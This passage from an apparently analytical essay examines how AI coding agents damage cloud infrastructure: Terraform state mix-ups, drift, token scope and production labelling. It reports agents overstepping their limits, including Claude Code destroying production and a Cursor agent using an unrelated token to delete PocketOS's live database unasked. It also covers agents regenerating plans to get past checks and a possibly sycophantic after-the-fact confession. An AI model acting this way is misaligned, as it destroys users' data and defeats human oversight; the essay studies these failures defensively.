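Grigorev has since moved his state file to S3. With remote storage, Brikman explains, Terraform loads the latest state before each plan or apply and saves it afterwards, so the record no longer depends on one laptop. A bucket name and a path within the bucket, called the key, identify the file on S3. AWS's *Backend best practices* uses the key `myapp/production/tfstate` as an example. An agent can learn from a key like this which project and environment the file is supposed to belong to, which it can't learn from the file's own fields.

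If Grigorev's state had been in S3 from the start, the first plan should have shown the five or six additions he expected. He would have had no duplicates to delete and no archive to bring over. But a destroy run would have been no safer, because every machine with the configuration and the credentials would have had the complete production state.

HashiCorp strongly recommends turning on versioning for the bucket, so a team can recover an earlier state file after an accidental deletion or a mistake. Versioning would help after an overwrite like the one on the laptop, but not after the destroy run, because recovering the state file does not bring back the deleted resources. Locking, which prevents two runs from using the same state at once, is also optional on S3 and off by default.

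Moving to remote storage can also leave a project with the wrong state. When someone adds an S3 backend to a project with a local state file, `terraform init` prompts the user to copy the existing state or start with an empty one. If an agent chooses the empty one, the state will be missing again, this time from the shared location. Brikman also warns about copying settings between projects. A backend block cannot contain variables, so teams often paste the same block into each project, and anyone who forgets to change the key gives the new project the old project's state.

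HashiCorp's `allowed_account_ids` setting restricts the S3 backend to specified AWS accounts to help prevent the destruction of a live environment. This is useful where production has its own account. Grigorev still keeps both of his projects in one account because he considers separate accounts too much overhead for one person.

### Separate state files

Claude Code's advice to keep the new website separate was an old lesson among Terraform users. In *terraform vpc and why you want a tfstate file per env* (charity.wtf, 2016), the engineer Charity Majors describes what happened when all her environments shared one state file. She was trying out a new type of database in staging when every full Terraform command began to crash. When she applied parts of the configuration separately to isolate the fault, Terraform sometimes created duplicates of whole networks and DNS zones. AWS allowed the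 duplicates, so she found out only when Terraform reached one of the few resource types whose names have to be unique. She deleted her entire infrastructure by hand three times. She had no customers yet, but estimated that the same problem in production would have caused an outage of more than 16 hours.

Her main conclusion was that every environment needs its own state file. Brikman goes further and recommends a separate folder and state file for each component within an environment, so that a routine change to a web server can't damage the network or the database. He advises against using workspaces to separate staging from production. Workspaces normally share storage and credentials, and an operator has to run a command to see which one is active, so it is easy to run `terraform destroy` in production by accident. An agent can run that command, `terraform workspace show`, before every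 change, but the credentials would still work in both environments.

A separate project for AI Shipping Labs would have helped Grigorev more than remote storage. Its state file would correctly have been empty. The missing production state file would not have affected it, and he would have had no reason to bring the archive into its folder.

He could probably have kept the savings as well. HashiCorp's `terraform_remote_state` lets one project read values that another has published in its state, such as the subnet identifier in HashiCorp's own example. The new site could have used the existing network this way without sharing a state file with the course database. While his state was still on a local disk, he could have copied the identifiers into the new configuration by hand.

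Separation adds some work, but not much for a small system. Teams have to run Terraform in several folders and either repeat some code or move it into shared modules. Existing systems are harder to split. Majors spent about ten hours rewriting her configuration, and moving production to its own state file without an interruption took roughly five hours of delicate editing. Grigorev has now put the new project in its own Terraform project.

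### Lineage checks and saved plans

Terraform's lineage check might have caught the swap, but the agent did not use the command that triggers it. According to HashiCorp's *terraform state push command*, the check on uploads covers local as well as remote state. It should have distinguished the production file from that evening's file. The agent instead unpacked an archive, an ordinary file operation that does not run Terraform. On its next run, Terraform reads whichever state file is there.

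An operator can also get around the check without the `-force` option. HashiCorp's *terraform apply command* lists an older `-state` option, which points a run at a different local file. In one of HashiCorp's repair procedures for its hosted service, the operator types the serial and lineage into the upload by hand. Checking these two fields therefore works well against accidental mix-ups but does little to stop an agent that is determined to get past an error.

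Software around Terraform can do the comparison itself, which is how Databricks fixed its tool. An agent's harness could similarly record the lineage after each Terraform run and stop if it has changed before the next one. This would have stopped the destroy command in Grigorev's case. The harness would need an exception for deliberate switches between projects, and someone would still have to tell it which lineage belongs to which project.

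Saved plans offer similar protection without any new software. Terraform rejects a saved plan if the serial has changed, as in the earlier example of the two engineers. According to *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"*, a thread on HashiCorp's forum, Terraform also compares the lineage and, if it differs, reports that the plan "does not match the given state".

The destroy command does not accept a saved plan, but an operator can get the same result in two steps:

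```
terraform plan -destroy -out=cleanup.tfplan
terraform apply cleanup.tfplan
```

If the agent had run the first command before unpacking the archive and the second afterwards, Terraform would have rejected the plan because its lineage would not have matched that of the new state. If the agent had run both after unpacking, the plan would have matched the production state, and Terraform would have deleted production without asking for confirmation. HashiCorp explains that Terraform treats passing a plan file as approval. The protection therefore depends on when the agent makes the plan and whether anyone reads it, which they can do with `terraform show`.

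Terraform can also reject a saved plan when nothing important has changed. *Showing what has changed on stale plan*, another forum thread, explains that the check for stale plans compares snapshots at a low level. People who often see false alarms get used to making a new plan and carrying on. An agent can do the same in seconds, and its new plan will match whatever state file is in the folder by then.

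Grigorev now reviews every plan and runs the commands himself. This avoids the danger as long as he reads the plans carefully, but the agent saves him less time than it used to.

### The objection that this was user error

Grigorev writes that the incident was his fault, and he told Rootly that he does not blame Claude. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots* attributes it to improper supervision. After dsr12 (2026) posted the story to the forum Hacker News as *I dropped our production database and now pay 10% more for AWS*, many commenters were harsher. grizmaldi pointed out that Terraform separates plan from apply so that somebody can check the plan before it is applied. Another commenter, x3n0ph3n3, listed five mistakes, including the local state file, the unconfirmed plan and the two projects in one state.

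They seem to be right about responsibility. Grigorev overruled the agent's advice, turned off its permission prompts and let the destroy command run. OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data*, an entry in the organisation's incident monitor, refers to the AI system's "use and malfunction". But that text is AI-generated and leaves out the recovery. Grigorev describes no malfunction in the software, and Terraform correctly carried out a bad choice by the agent.

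Grigorev knew Terraform well, so calling the deletion user error does not explain why he made the mistake. He told Rootly that, working by hand, he would not have unpacked his production state into the working folder and then run destroy, because he knows exactly what that does. He made the mistake while half-watching an agent carry out the steps. More careful supervision would have prevented the deletion, but so would an agent that ran `terraform plan -destroy` before proposing `terraform destroy`.

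## Resources and changes the state file does not show

An agent with the right state file, refreshed a minute ago, can still miss running resources because Terraform records only those that someone has put under its management. Colleagues can also change managed resources without using Terraform.

### Drift, unmanaged resources and orphaned resources

Drift is a difference between the live infrastructure and what its configuration specifies. If the configuration specifies a small server and an engineer switches it to a larger size in the web console, the server has drifted. An unmanaged resource is one that no state file in use records, such as a database that a developer created from the command line. An orphaned resource is one that nobody needs anymore, such as a disk left over after a team deleted its server.

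A resource is unmanaged if no state file records it, which is different from being orphaned, meaning that nobody needs it any more. The test environment of a finished project can stay in a state file for years, so it is orphaned but still managed. A company's busiest database may be unmanaged because someone set it up by hand before the company adopted Terraform.

HashiCorp's tutorial *Manage resource drift* produces both drift and an unmanaged resource with a few commands. The reader uses Terraform to build a server with a security group (a set of AWS firewall rules) that allows administrators to log in on port 22. The reader then uses the command line, outside Terraform, to create a second group that allows web traffic on port 8080 and attach it to the server in place of the first. The server has now drifted, and the second group is unmanaged. A refresh-only plan shows that the server's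 group identifier has changed, but not which port the new group opens.

If the reader ran an ordinary apply at this point, Terraform would put the first group back. The server's web page on port 8080 would become unreachable, and the handmade group would stay in the account with no server using it, probably as an orphan.

HashiCorp defines drift in two ways. In *Detecting and Managing Drift with Terraform*, it compares the real infrastructure with the configuration, as this section does. In its refresh-only tutorial, it compares the infrastructure with the state. After `terraform apply -refresh-only`, there is still drift under the first definition but not the second. The command copies the new group's identifier into the state file, but the configuration still names the old group, and the next ordinary apply will restore the old group. To preserve a colleague's change, an agent that ran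 this command would also have to edit the configuration and import the new group.

### Why engineers cause drift on purpose

Yang and colleagues report from interviews with a major cloud provider that engineers often have good reasons for bypassing Terraform. During an outage, they need a fix to take effect at once. When they tune performance, they may try many values of one setting, and clicking a button for each trial is much quicker than editing and deploying code. While debugging a live system, they switch on extra logging or build a temporary dashboard. These changes cause drift, which remains if nobody copies them into the configuration afterwards.

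The next apply then reverses the change. In an example from HashiCorp's older guide, someone had edited a tag by hand at the console. The plan contains the line `tags.drift_example: "v2" => "v1"` and counts it as one change. A line for an edit that somebody had requested would look the same. Terraform lists the reversal in the plan but cannot detect whether "v2" was deliberate.

Suppose an engineer stops an outage by raising a load balancer's timeout from 30 to 120 seconds. Later, an agent is asked to add a storage bucket, and its plan reads "1 to add, 1 to change, 0 to destroy". Adding a bucket should not change anything else, and that is the only clue that applying the plan will also reset the timeout to 30 seconds and bring back the outage.

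Unmanaged resources cause a different problem, because Terraform ignores them. In the earlier example, the configuration has three servers and a colleague added two more by hand. If an agent changes the number in the configuration from three to five to match, Terraform will build another two, and the company will have seven. The agent has to import the two existing servers first.

Teams can use Terraform's `ignore_changes` option to allow drift in chosen settings, such as those that another program adjusts frequently. Terraform then disregards those settings when it computes a plan. In HashiCorp's demonstration, the server runs a different system image from the one in the configuration, and Terraform prints "No changes. Infrastructure is up-to-date." Terraform also doesn't check software that someone has installed inside a server, so an agent can't treat "No changes" as proof that everything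 matches the configuration.

### Refreshing, scanning and reading the audit log

An operator can find out what exists by refreshing the resources in Terraform's state, scanning the whole account, or reading the provider's audit log of API calls. The scan and log entries in this table are for AWS.

| Method | What it misses | Cost | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terraform refresh | Every resource without a binding, and software inside servers | At least one query for most recorded resources | None beyond the run itself |
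| Account scan | Unsupported resource types, regions outside the search, and whatever the credential cannot see | Setup and permissions, plus constant API calls if a product does its own scanning | Minutes for a new resource, sometimes up to 36 hours |
| Audit log | Resources that nobody changed in the logged period and, by default, most use of a resource | 90 days of history free, with setup and storage for more | About five minutes on average, with no guarantee |

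AWS Resource Explorer scans an account's resources and keeps a searchable index of them. AWS's *Troubleshooting Resource Explorer search issues* lists more than ten reasons why a resource may be missing from the results. For example, the first indexing can take up to 36 hours, some resource types are not supported, and a search covers all regions only if the user runs it in the region that holds the combined index. Later changes normally appear sooner, but AWS warns that they can also take up to 36 hours to spread across the service.

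Search results also depend on the user's permissions. According to AWS's *Resource types you can search for with Resource Explorer*, a user with the basic read-only permissions can immediately search all tagged resources, but can search untagged resources only if they are newer than the feature. Older untagged resources are probably the ones a team is most likely to have forgotten.

Terraform has had its own search command, `terraform query`, since version 1.14. HashiCorp's *Import existing resources in bulk* explains that each query covers one resource type and returns at most 100 results unless the user raises the limit. An agent that gets exactly 100 servers back should suspect there are more.

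HashiCorp's *Terraform search and import* demonstrates the command by finding six unmanaged servers, but the query selects servers with the tag `ManagedBy` set to "unmanaged", so somebody had already found and labelled them. A broader query would also return servers that Terraform manages, and HashiCorp offers the comparison with managed resources only through its hosted service. Importing servers can also change them. In the demonstration, the import changed all six, though only their names and tags.

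Without the hosted service, an agent has to do the comparison itself. Let L be everything a scan finds and S₁ to Sₙ the resources recorded in each of the company's n state files. The unmanaged resources are then

L \ (S₁ ∪ S₂ ∪ … ∪ Sₙ).

An agent usually has one state file. If it subtracts only that file's resources from its scan, the remainder will contain every resource that other teams manage with Terraform, including production databases. An agent with broad credentials and instructions to delete whatever Terraform doesn't manage could then delete all of these, even though its scan was complete and its state file correct.

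Audit logs avoid some of these gaps because they record changes as they happen. According to AWS, the free history in its audit log, CloudTrail, goes back 90 days, shows one region at a time and covers only management events, which are operations that create, change or delete resources. A database built two years ago and not altered since does not appear in that history. A team that wants a longer record has to set up a trail, which saves the log to storage, but a trail covers only events after the team creates it.

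The delay in CloudTrail's logs is short but could matter during an incident. AWS's *Getting and viewing your CloudTrail log files* gives an average of about five minutes, which AWS does not guarantee. An agent that checks the log two minutes after a colleague's emergency fix may find nothing. AWS's *CloudTrail concepts* says that events do not appear in any specific order, so the last line may not be the latest change.

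### NSync and repairs based on the audit log

Yang and colleagues built NSync, an agent system that reads the audit log and updates the Terraform configuration to include changes people have made elsewhere. Since every tool works through the provider's API, they expect the log to contain every change. (This is nearly right, although AWS says that CloudTrail covers most of its services, not all.)

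Most events in the log are irrelevant. In the largest project tested, a log averaged 3,736 events, of which about eight changed anything. NSync first discards read-only calls and failed retries. A language model then labels each remaining call as creating, deleting, updating, attaching or detaching something. Keyword matching would often mislabel these calls. For example, `CreateTags` updates an existing resource, and `RunInstances` creates a server.

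NSync next groups the calls by resource and reduces each group to its net effect. If someone created a server and then adjusted it four times, NSync keeps only the creation, because it can look up the final settings later. If someone attached a disk, detached it and attached it again, it keeps one attachment. Yang and colleagues call the result the "intent" of the change, although it summarizes what changed and doesn't include the reason.

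A second agent then edits the configuration. Software repair agents normally run their edited program, see which tests fail and try again. NSync cannot do this, because running an edited Terraform configuration means applying it, which would alter live infrastructure. `terraform plan` is a poor substitute because it treats the outdated configuration as correct and proposes to undo the colleague's changes. It also cannot fully check resources that Terraform doesn't yet manage.

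NSync's agent works with read-only tools. One of them, `drift_report`, cuts the plan down to the resources that differ and shows where each is defined in the code. Another, `self_critique`, lists the agent's edits so far and requires the agent to justify them. The agent also keeps separate notes for each project on successful repairs and consults them during later repairs.

To test NSync, the researchers produced 372 drift scenarios from five public Terraform projects of 47 to 1,930 resources each, basing most scenarios on AWS's instructions for routine operations. For each scenario, they wrote a changed version of the configuration, which served as the correct answer, and applied it from a separate directory so that the original directory had no record of the change. A repair counted as correct if a plan against the true state proposed nothing except imports.

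The baseline was an ordinary agent with the same model (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, now several generations old), the same log of changes and a shell. It got at least one of three attempts right in 71% of scenarios (pass@3), compared with 95% for NSync and 97% for NSync with its accumulated notes. The shares of single attempts that were correct (pass@1) were 49%, 76% and 80%, respectively.

The relevant score for an agent that works unattended is pass@1. Three attempts help only if somebody can tell which one is right, and the experiment used an answer key for that, which a real company does not have. With a pass@1 of 0.80, about one repair in five is wrong. If errors were independent, an agent that made ten repairs would get all of them right only about 11 per cent of the time (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11). A wrong repair does no harm until it is applied. A person may catch it in the plan, but an unattended agent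 would apply it.

Retries also helped the ordinary agent less than its pass@1 of 0.49 might suggest. If its three attempts had been independent, at least one would have succeeded 87 per cent of the time (1 − 0.51³), but the actual figure was 71 per cent. The agent tended to fail repeatedly on the same scenarios. According to Yang and colleagues, its context filled up with plan output, and it sometimes concluded that applying the current configuration would fix the drift. Doing so would have undone the changes it was supposed to record.

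Most of NSync's advantage seems to come from how it presents the drift. On one of the five projects, removing `drift_report` lowered pass@3 from 0.98 to 0.60, about the same as the ordinary agent's 0.57. Removing the step that summarises the log left the score at 0.98 and mainly increased the cost. The notes did not always help. On another project, pass@1 was 0.65 with them and 0.70 without.

The test logs were probably simpler than real ones. Terraform made every change, so the logs contained none of the false starts an engineer might make while working by hand in a console during an outage.

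NSync has a larger limitation: it assumes people want to keep all drift. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that some changes should be reversed and leave the distinction to future work. If an engineer opened a firewall port for an hour of debugging and forgot to close it, an ordinary apply would close it. NSync would instead write the open port into the configuration, and every later apply would keep it open.

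### RIVA and tools that return wrong answers

NSync relies on its tools to report the infrastructure correctly. Tools can fail without giving an error, as when Terraform looked in the wrong region and reported that a running server "has been deleted". *RIVA* (Abuzakuk, Crijns and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tool that checks whether a machine is reachable using an address from a fixed list. If the network has reassigned that address to another device, the tool reports success and the agent concludes that the original machine is healthy.

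The RIVA system divides the work between two agents. The verifier goes through the specification, picks a property to check and interprets the evidence. The tool generation agent finds a way to check that property, runs it and writes the command, the output and a short analysis into a shared history. The verifier cannot reach a conclusion until the history contains K checks of the property, each with a different tool. If K is 2, for instance, RIVA might read a program's logs through the usual command and also open the log files directly on the machine.

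The researchers tested RIVA on AIOpsLab, a Microsoft Research benchmark in which agents detect, locate and diagnose faults in a running application. To imitate a broken tool, they made either the log-reading or the metric-reading command return empty text. The baseline was ReAct, a common design in which a single agent alternates between reasoning and using tools. The table gives the percentage of tasks each system completed.

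| Agent | All tools working | Logs empty | Metrics empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 28.0 | 25.9 | 28.6 |
| RIVA, K = 1 | 27.7 | 24.8 | 29.0 |
| RIVA, K = 2 | 43.8 | 46.7 | 53.3 |
| RIVA, K = 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

RIVA's results are better evidence that a second check helps in general than that it protects against false output. Averaged over the two broken tools, ReAct completed 27.3 per cent of tasks and RIVA with two checks completed 50.0 per cent. Abuzakuk and colleagues describe this as recovering accuracy lost to broken tools, but those tools had lowered ReAct's completion rate by less than one percentage point on average, and RIVA did better with a broken tool than with working ones.

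In the tasks that required locating a fault, empty logs halved the success of both agents, from 22.2 to 11.1 per cent for ReAct and from 40 to 20 per cent for RIVA, so these results give no clear sign that RIVA protects against empty logs. In the detection tasks, ReAct did better when the logs were empty, apparently because it went straight to the metrics, which are shorter and easier to interpret.

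The RIVA paper attributes most of RIVA's gain with working tools to splitting the job between two agents. But in the paper's table, RIVA with K set to 1 has the same two agents and does no better than ReAct, so the gain seems to come from the second check.

The zeros for K = 3 occur because the benchmark rarely offers three distinct ways to check the same thing, so the agents kept looking for a third until they ran out of steps. A rule that an agent must confirm everything three times could stall it in the same way. The researchers suggest letting the agent continue with lower confidence instead.

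RIVA depends on the assumption that two different tools are unlikely to be wrong in the same way. That assumption is less safe for cloud inventories than for logs. If an agent's region setting is wrong, Terraform and AWS's command line tool may both look in the wrong region and fail to find the server. A credential for the wrong account can cause the same failure. A second check is much more useful if it does not share the first one's settings. For example, the agent could look for the server's identifier in an index that covers all regions.

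The benchmark also contains no Terraform drift as such, and Abuzakuk and colleagues consider it too restrictive for a full test of RIVA.

### tfdrift and the changes it filters out

A large company may instead get so many drift reports that nobody reads them. Bhagvanthakur (2026), in *Demo*, presents tfdrift, a tool that runs `terraform plan` and sorts the differences into four levels of severity. It uses more than 60 rules, all of which operators can read and edit. The tool rates changes to firewall rules and access permissions as critical, changes to server sizes or database versions as high, and changes to tags and descriptions as low. It rates anything that no rule covers as medium.

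Bhagvanthakur tested the tool in a sandbox with 847 AWS resources by introducing 62 changes, 8 of which concerned security. The tool rated 17 of the 62 changes high or critical, a 73 per cent reduction in alerts. According to the paper, these 17 included 94 per cent of the security-relevant changes.

The same sentence gives the count as 7 of 8, which is 87.5 per cent. No count out of eight comes to 94 per cent, so the "missing 6 per cent" is one missed change in eight. The missed change was to the runtime of a Lambda function (the language version AWS uses to run a small program), and the tool rated it medium. With only eight cases, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the share detected runs from about 47 to almost 100 per cent. Bhagvanthakur also cautions that the figure only indicates a direction.

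The 73 per cent reduction depends on the mix of changes. More than half of the 62 came from autoscaling, in which the cloud automatically adds and removes servers as demand rises and falls. A company with less autoscaling might see a smaller reduction.

The tool can also miss drift before any filtering begins. At first, it could not scan 80 per cent of the Terraform projects in the sandbox because files with input values were missing. After Bhagvanthakur made the tool look for those files automatically, it could scan 85 per cent. Drift in the remaining 15 per cent would produce no alert. Unmanaged resources would not produce an alert in any project, because the tool depends on `terraform plan`.

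Tags would be another problem for an agent that used the tool to decide what to look at. The tool treats them as operationally insignificant, which is reasonable for a security team with too many alerts. But many companies use a tag to mark which environment a resource belongs to. If a colleague changed a database's tag from "staging" to "production" because customers had started using the database, the tool would rate that change low.

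### Why a resource exists and who relies on it

Suppose an agent has instructions to reduce the cloud bill, and a complete scan finds a server that no state file records. The server has been almost idle for a month. It might be an orphan, like the idle machines HashiCorp describes that outlast the application they served. It could also be a standby that takes over if the main server fails, or a machine that runs the accounts once a year. The inventory entry could look the same in all three cases.

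The audit log can show who created the server and when, if that happened recently enough, but not why. The agent can then ask that person, though they may have left the company. By default, the log also leaves out data events, such as reading a file from a storage bucket or running a function, because they are numerous and AWS charges extra for them. A bucket that thousands of customers read from every day can therefore look unused.

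Network records such as AWS flow logs show the traffic to and from a machine, so an agent can find out which other machines connect to it. Regular traffic from a customer-facing application is a strong reason not to delete a server. A month without traffic is much weaker evidence that deleting it is safe, because a standby server or one used only for the yearly accounts would also show no traffic.

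## Which resources are production

A resource is production if real users depend on it or on the data it holds for them, even indirectly. If customers use a website, the website uses a database, and the database keeps its files on a storage volume, all three are production. A resource doesn't become production just by depending on one that is. For example, a staging service can read the same database without becoming production, because no customer would notice if the service disappeared.

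Whether a resource is production depends on how people use it, but a provider's API mostly describes how it was set up. For example, Railway, a cloud hosting platform, has a command line tool that lists a customer's storage volumes. According to the source code Railway publishes, each entry gives the volume's name, size, status, the service attached to it and the folder where that service finds it. None of these fields has to change when the first customer signs up. Some APIs also return signs of use, such as the number of open connections, but that number doesn't distinguish ten customers from ten automated tests.

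A resource can therefore become production without anyone changing it. A prototype becomes production when a customer starts to rely on it, so a label that was correct in March may be wrong by June.

### Names, tags, workspaces, accounts and credentials

Since operators can't look up dependence directly, they use markers. Some only provide information, which helps only if the agent checks it and draws the right conclusion. Others can also block a request, even when the agent is mistaken about what it is changing.

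| Marker | Who maintains it | How it goes wrong | Whether it can block a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Whoever creates the resource | Defaults, near-identical names, use that changes later | No |
| Tag | Whoever creates the resource, sometimes under a company policy | Missing, out of date, or copied along with the resource | Only if an access rule refers to it |
| Terraform workspace | The people who run Terraform | The wrong one is active | Only within Terraform |
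| Separate cloud account | Usually a central team | A live resource sits in the test account, or access crosses accounts | Yes, if the credential works in only one account |
| Separate credential | Whoever issues and stores it | Too broad, or available in the wrong environment | Yes, for anything outside its scope |

Names are the weakest of these. Railway's *Environments* explains that every new project starts with an environment called "production", so a student's first experiment has that label even though it has no users. An agent that trusted the name there would be too careful, but it could do damage if it trusted the name of a database called "test-2" that customers had been using for a year. Render, another hosting platform, suggests the names "Production" and "Staging" but applies no special logic to either. Environments in a Render project also share a network, so a staging service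 with the right address and password could connect to a production database.

An agent can also apply the wrong label itself. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, relays a developer's Reddit post about an agent running Claude Opus 5 that wiped a personal website's live database. The agent was using Prisma, a tool that manages the structure of a database. For some jobs, Prisma needs a "shadow" database, which it empties and rebuilds from a set of files. The agent gave Prisma the live database's address as the shadow database. The reset affected all 22 tables, including those for users and reviews, and two tables disappeared because the files predated them. The developer recovered part of the data from backups. Prisma treats any database it receives as a shadow as disposable, so a clearer name would have helped only if the agent had paid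 attention to it.

Tags are easier for a program to use than names, since a company can agree on one tag, such as `environment`, with a fixed list of values. On AWS, an administrator can also write an access rule that stops a credential from deleting anything tagged as production, for operations that support such rules. But this rule doesn't protect untagged resources, and an agent that may edit tags can remove the production tag and then delete the resource. A safer rule lets the agent delete only resources tagged as disposable and doesn't let it change that tag. Untagged resources are then protected, and forgetting to tag a disposable one only means that the agent can't delete it.

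A Terraform workspace restricts only commands run through Terraform. Since workspaces normally share a credential, an agent in the staging workspace can still delete a production server with the provider's command line tool.

Separate accounts give much stronger protection, because a credential for the test account gives no access to the production account unless an administrator grants it. But if a team lets customers use a prototype in the test account, the boundary doesn't protect that prototype from agents working there.

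Credentials can also separate staging from production within one account. Railway's *Isolate Staging from Production for Compliance* recommends giving each environment its own passwords and keys. On Railway, a database can have the same internal address in staging and production, because the address leads to a different machine in each, so an agent can't tell from the address which environment it is in. According to the guide, when a team creates staging by duplicating production, Railway copies the settings that hold passwords, except for those the team has sealed. An unsealed key to an outside service, such as a payment processor, would then give staging the same access to that service as production.

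### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. Its founder, Jer Crane, described the loss of its production database in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The company used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in Cursor, a coding tool, and hosted its database on Railway.

By Crane's account, the agent was doing a routine task in staging when it found that two credentials did not match. It decided to fix this by deleting a Railway volume, which nobody had asked it to do. It searched for a token and found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove custom domains. The agent used it to send a single request, which deleted the production database.

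The volume's backups also seemed to be gone, and the most recent one Crane could recover was three months old. The next morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping those companies reconstruct reservations from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. In a 27 April post quoted by Tom's Hardware, Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data, and Railway confirmed this by email to Live Science.

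Reports differ on the date of the deletion. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* and the entry on the AI Incident Database's *Jer Crane* page give 24 April 2026, while The Deep Dive's *An AI Coding Agent Deleted a Startup’s Entire Database in 9 Seconds* gives 25 April. Crane's own post supports 24 April, which was a Friday. Writing on a Saturday, he said the deletion happened on Friday afternoon and called 23 April the day before the incident. He probably published the post on 25 April.

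PocketOS had separate staging and production environments, and the agent was working in the right one. But the deletion request identified the volume by a string of letters and digits that didn't show which environment it belonged to, and the token was valid in both. Moving production to a separate Railway workspace (a group of projects that a team shares) would not have helped. Mahmoud Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's account of the incident, reports that the token had account scope, which covers every workspace its owner belongs to.

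Restricting the production environment, a feature Railway sells on its Enterprise plan, would not have helped either. The restriction doesn't apply to administrators, and the founder of a small company is presumably one. Railway's *Public API* states that an account token can do anything its owner is authorised to do.

### The dispute over token scope

Token scope is the set of operations that a stored credential allows and the resources it allows them on. Crane writes that Railway's tokens had no limits by operation, environment or resource, so every token was effectively "root", with full administrative power. Abdelwahab replies that Railway also had narrower tokens, including a single-project token that could be limited to one environment, and that PocketOS's token was of the broadest kind.

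Railway is right about environments. A version of its *Public API Reference* from before the incident describes three types of token. A personal token reached everything in the user's account, a team token everything belonging to a team, and a project token only one environment of one project.

Crane appears to be right about operations. The documentation distinguishes those tokens only by where they work, and it describes no way to create one that can change domains but not delete volumes. Railway does have a fourth method, OAuth, in which a user approves particular permissions, but Abdelwahab describes it as intended for outside applications that act on a user's behalf.

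A project token might therefore not have prevented the deletion of the database. PocketOS needed the token to manage domains for its services. If those were its live services, as seems likely, a project token would have had to work in the production environment. Since it wouldn't have been limited to particular operations, it could presumably have deleted the production volume. It would have protected PocketOS's other projects and environments, but the agent didn't touch those. Preventing the deletion would have required a token limited to domain changes, or storing the token where the agent couldn't read it.

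Choosing the narrowest token also takes some knowledge of Railway. In veveeavatar's *My manus ai cannot use my railway token to config*, a Railway support thread about an AI agent that could not get its token to work, Railway's help bot explains that some ordinary commands need an account or workspace token. In another thread, jjao's *RAILWAY_API_TOKEN not Working*, a user had to switch from a workspace token to an account token and said he had not realised they were different. It is unclear from either thread whether a project token would have worked for domains, but they show why a developer who had run into a few permission errors might create the broadest token and stop thinking about it.

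Crane complains that the page where users create tokens gave no warning of what the token could do, and Abdelwahab concedes that it didn't make the right choice obvious. Railway now tells developers and agents to "choose the narrowest token that does the job". This is good advice, but a user who ignores it still gets a token that works everywhere.

### What the agent wrote afterwards

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume. It answered that it had guessed the deletion "would be scoped to staging only" and had not verified this or checked whether the two environments shared the volume's identifier. It then listed the rules it had broken. Crane and much of the press called this a confession.

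A language model writes such an answer after the event, from the text in its context. That text would have included Crane's question and evidence of the damage, and probably the company's rules against destructive commands. A model could use this to write a convincing account of carelessness, whether or not the account matched what had produced the command. Live Science adds that agents can be sycophantic, and Futurism does not consider Crane's story wholly reliable because so much of it comes from the agent's self-diagnosis.

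The session log would be better evidence. It should show whether the agent checked which environment the volume belonged to before deleting the volume. Any reasoning the agent wrote before the deletion would also at least not be a response to an angry customer. Crane's post reproduces the deletion request and the later explanation, but not the steps that led to the request.

The guess is at least plausible. Railway's documentation says that all changes to a service apply to a single environment, and an agent or a person could easily assume the same about the volume attached to that service. But Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* distinguishes a volume from a "volume instance", which is the volume as it exists in one environment, and deletion applies to the volume rather than to a single instance. In the source code of a version of Railway's command line tool from after the incident,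 the requests to attach and detach a volume specify an environment, but the request to delete one specifies only the volume.

So the agent may have deleted a volume that both environments used, or one that only production used. Abdelwahab calls it a production volume but doesn't mention whether staging used it too. Crane doesn't make this clear either.

Whether the volume was shared with staging or existed only in production affects which check could have prevented the loss. Before deleting a volume, Railway's command line tool looks for it in the selected environment and stops if it isn't there. With staging selected, the tool would have refused to delete a volume that existed only in production. It would have found a shared volume, and its confirmation prompt gives the volume's name but not the environment. If the tool already worked this way in April, the agent bypassed both steps by calling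 the API directly.

Abdelwahab argues that a human knows "production" and "staging" mean different things, even when the API treats them the same. But knowing the difference is often not enough. On 13 April 2026, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another Railway customer reported a similar mistake in *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026). A PostgreSQL database would not start because two volumes were attached at the same folder, so the customer deleted one, and it was the one with the production data. The customer evidently knew what production was, but not which volume held it. The customer might have been able to tell them apart by comparing how much data each contained.

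### A staging service that reads a production database

In *Data sync between environments*, a Railway user describes changing data in production and then seeing the changes in staging. The two services' database addresses differed only in the user name and password. That would be normal on Railway even if the databases were separate, so it's impossible to tell from the addresses whether the two environments shared a database.

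An agent could settle this by querying the databases instead of comparing their addresses. PostgreSQL generates an identifier when a database server is first set up, and the agent can read it through both the staging and production services' connections. Different identifiers mean different servers. If they match, staging is using either the production database or a low-level copy of it, which keeps the original identifier. The agent could then check the production database's list of open connections, which should include one from the staging service if that service is running and using the production database.

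If the database turns out to be shared, it is production, but the staging service still isn't. The agent could delete the service without harming customers, but it could not safely run the service's tests if one of them begins by clearing the tables. To judge a command, the agent needs to know everything the command can write to, and the environment where the agent started is a poor guide to that. A read-only database credential would make this setup much less dangerous, although a heavy query from staging could still slow the site down.

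### A volume in two environments

A Railway user, aharrell, had cloned a production application into staging and wanted staging to use a different volume. The dashboard offered to wipe the volume or delete it. Either could destroy production's data if production used the same volume.

The agent would first have to list the volumes in each environment and compare their identifiers, which Railway's command line tool includes in its machine-readable output. If the same identifier appears in both lists, the agent should treat deleting that volume as a change to production.

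Even if both environments show the same volume identifier, they may not share data. According to Railway's guide, a duplicated environment gets its own data, and the API has a separate volume instance for each environment. One identifier could therefore cover two sets of files. In that case, writing a file in staging would be harmless, but deleting the volume might remove both sets. Different amounts of stored data would suggest separate copies. The request to detach a volume specifies an environment, so detaching it from staging looks better than deleting it, but an agent should try this on a volume nobody needs before relying on it.

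### A test server that a customer has come to use

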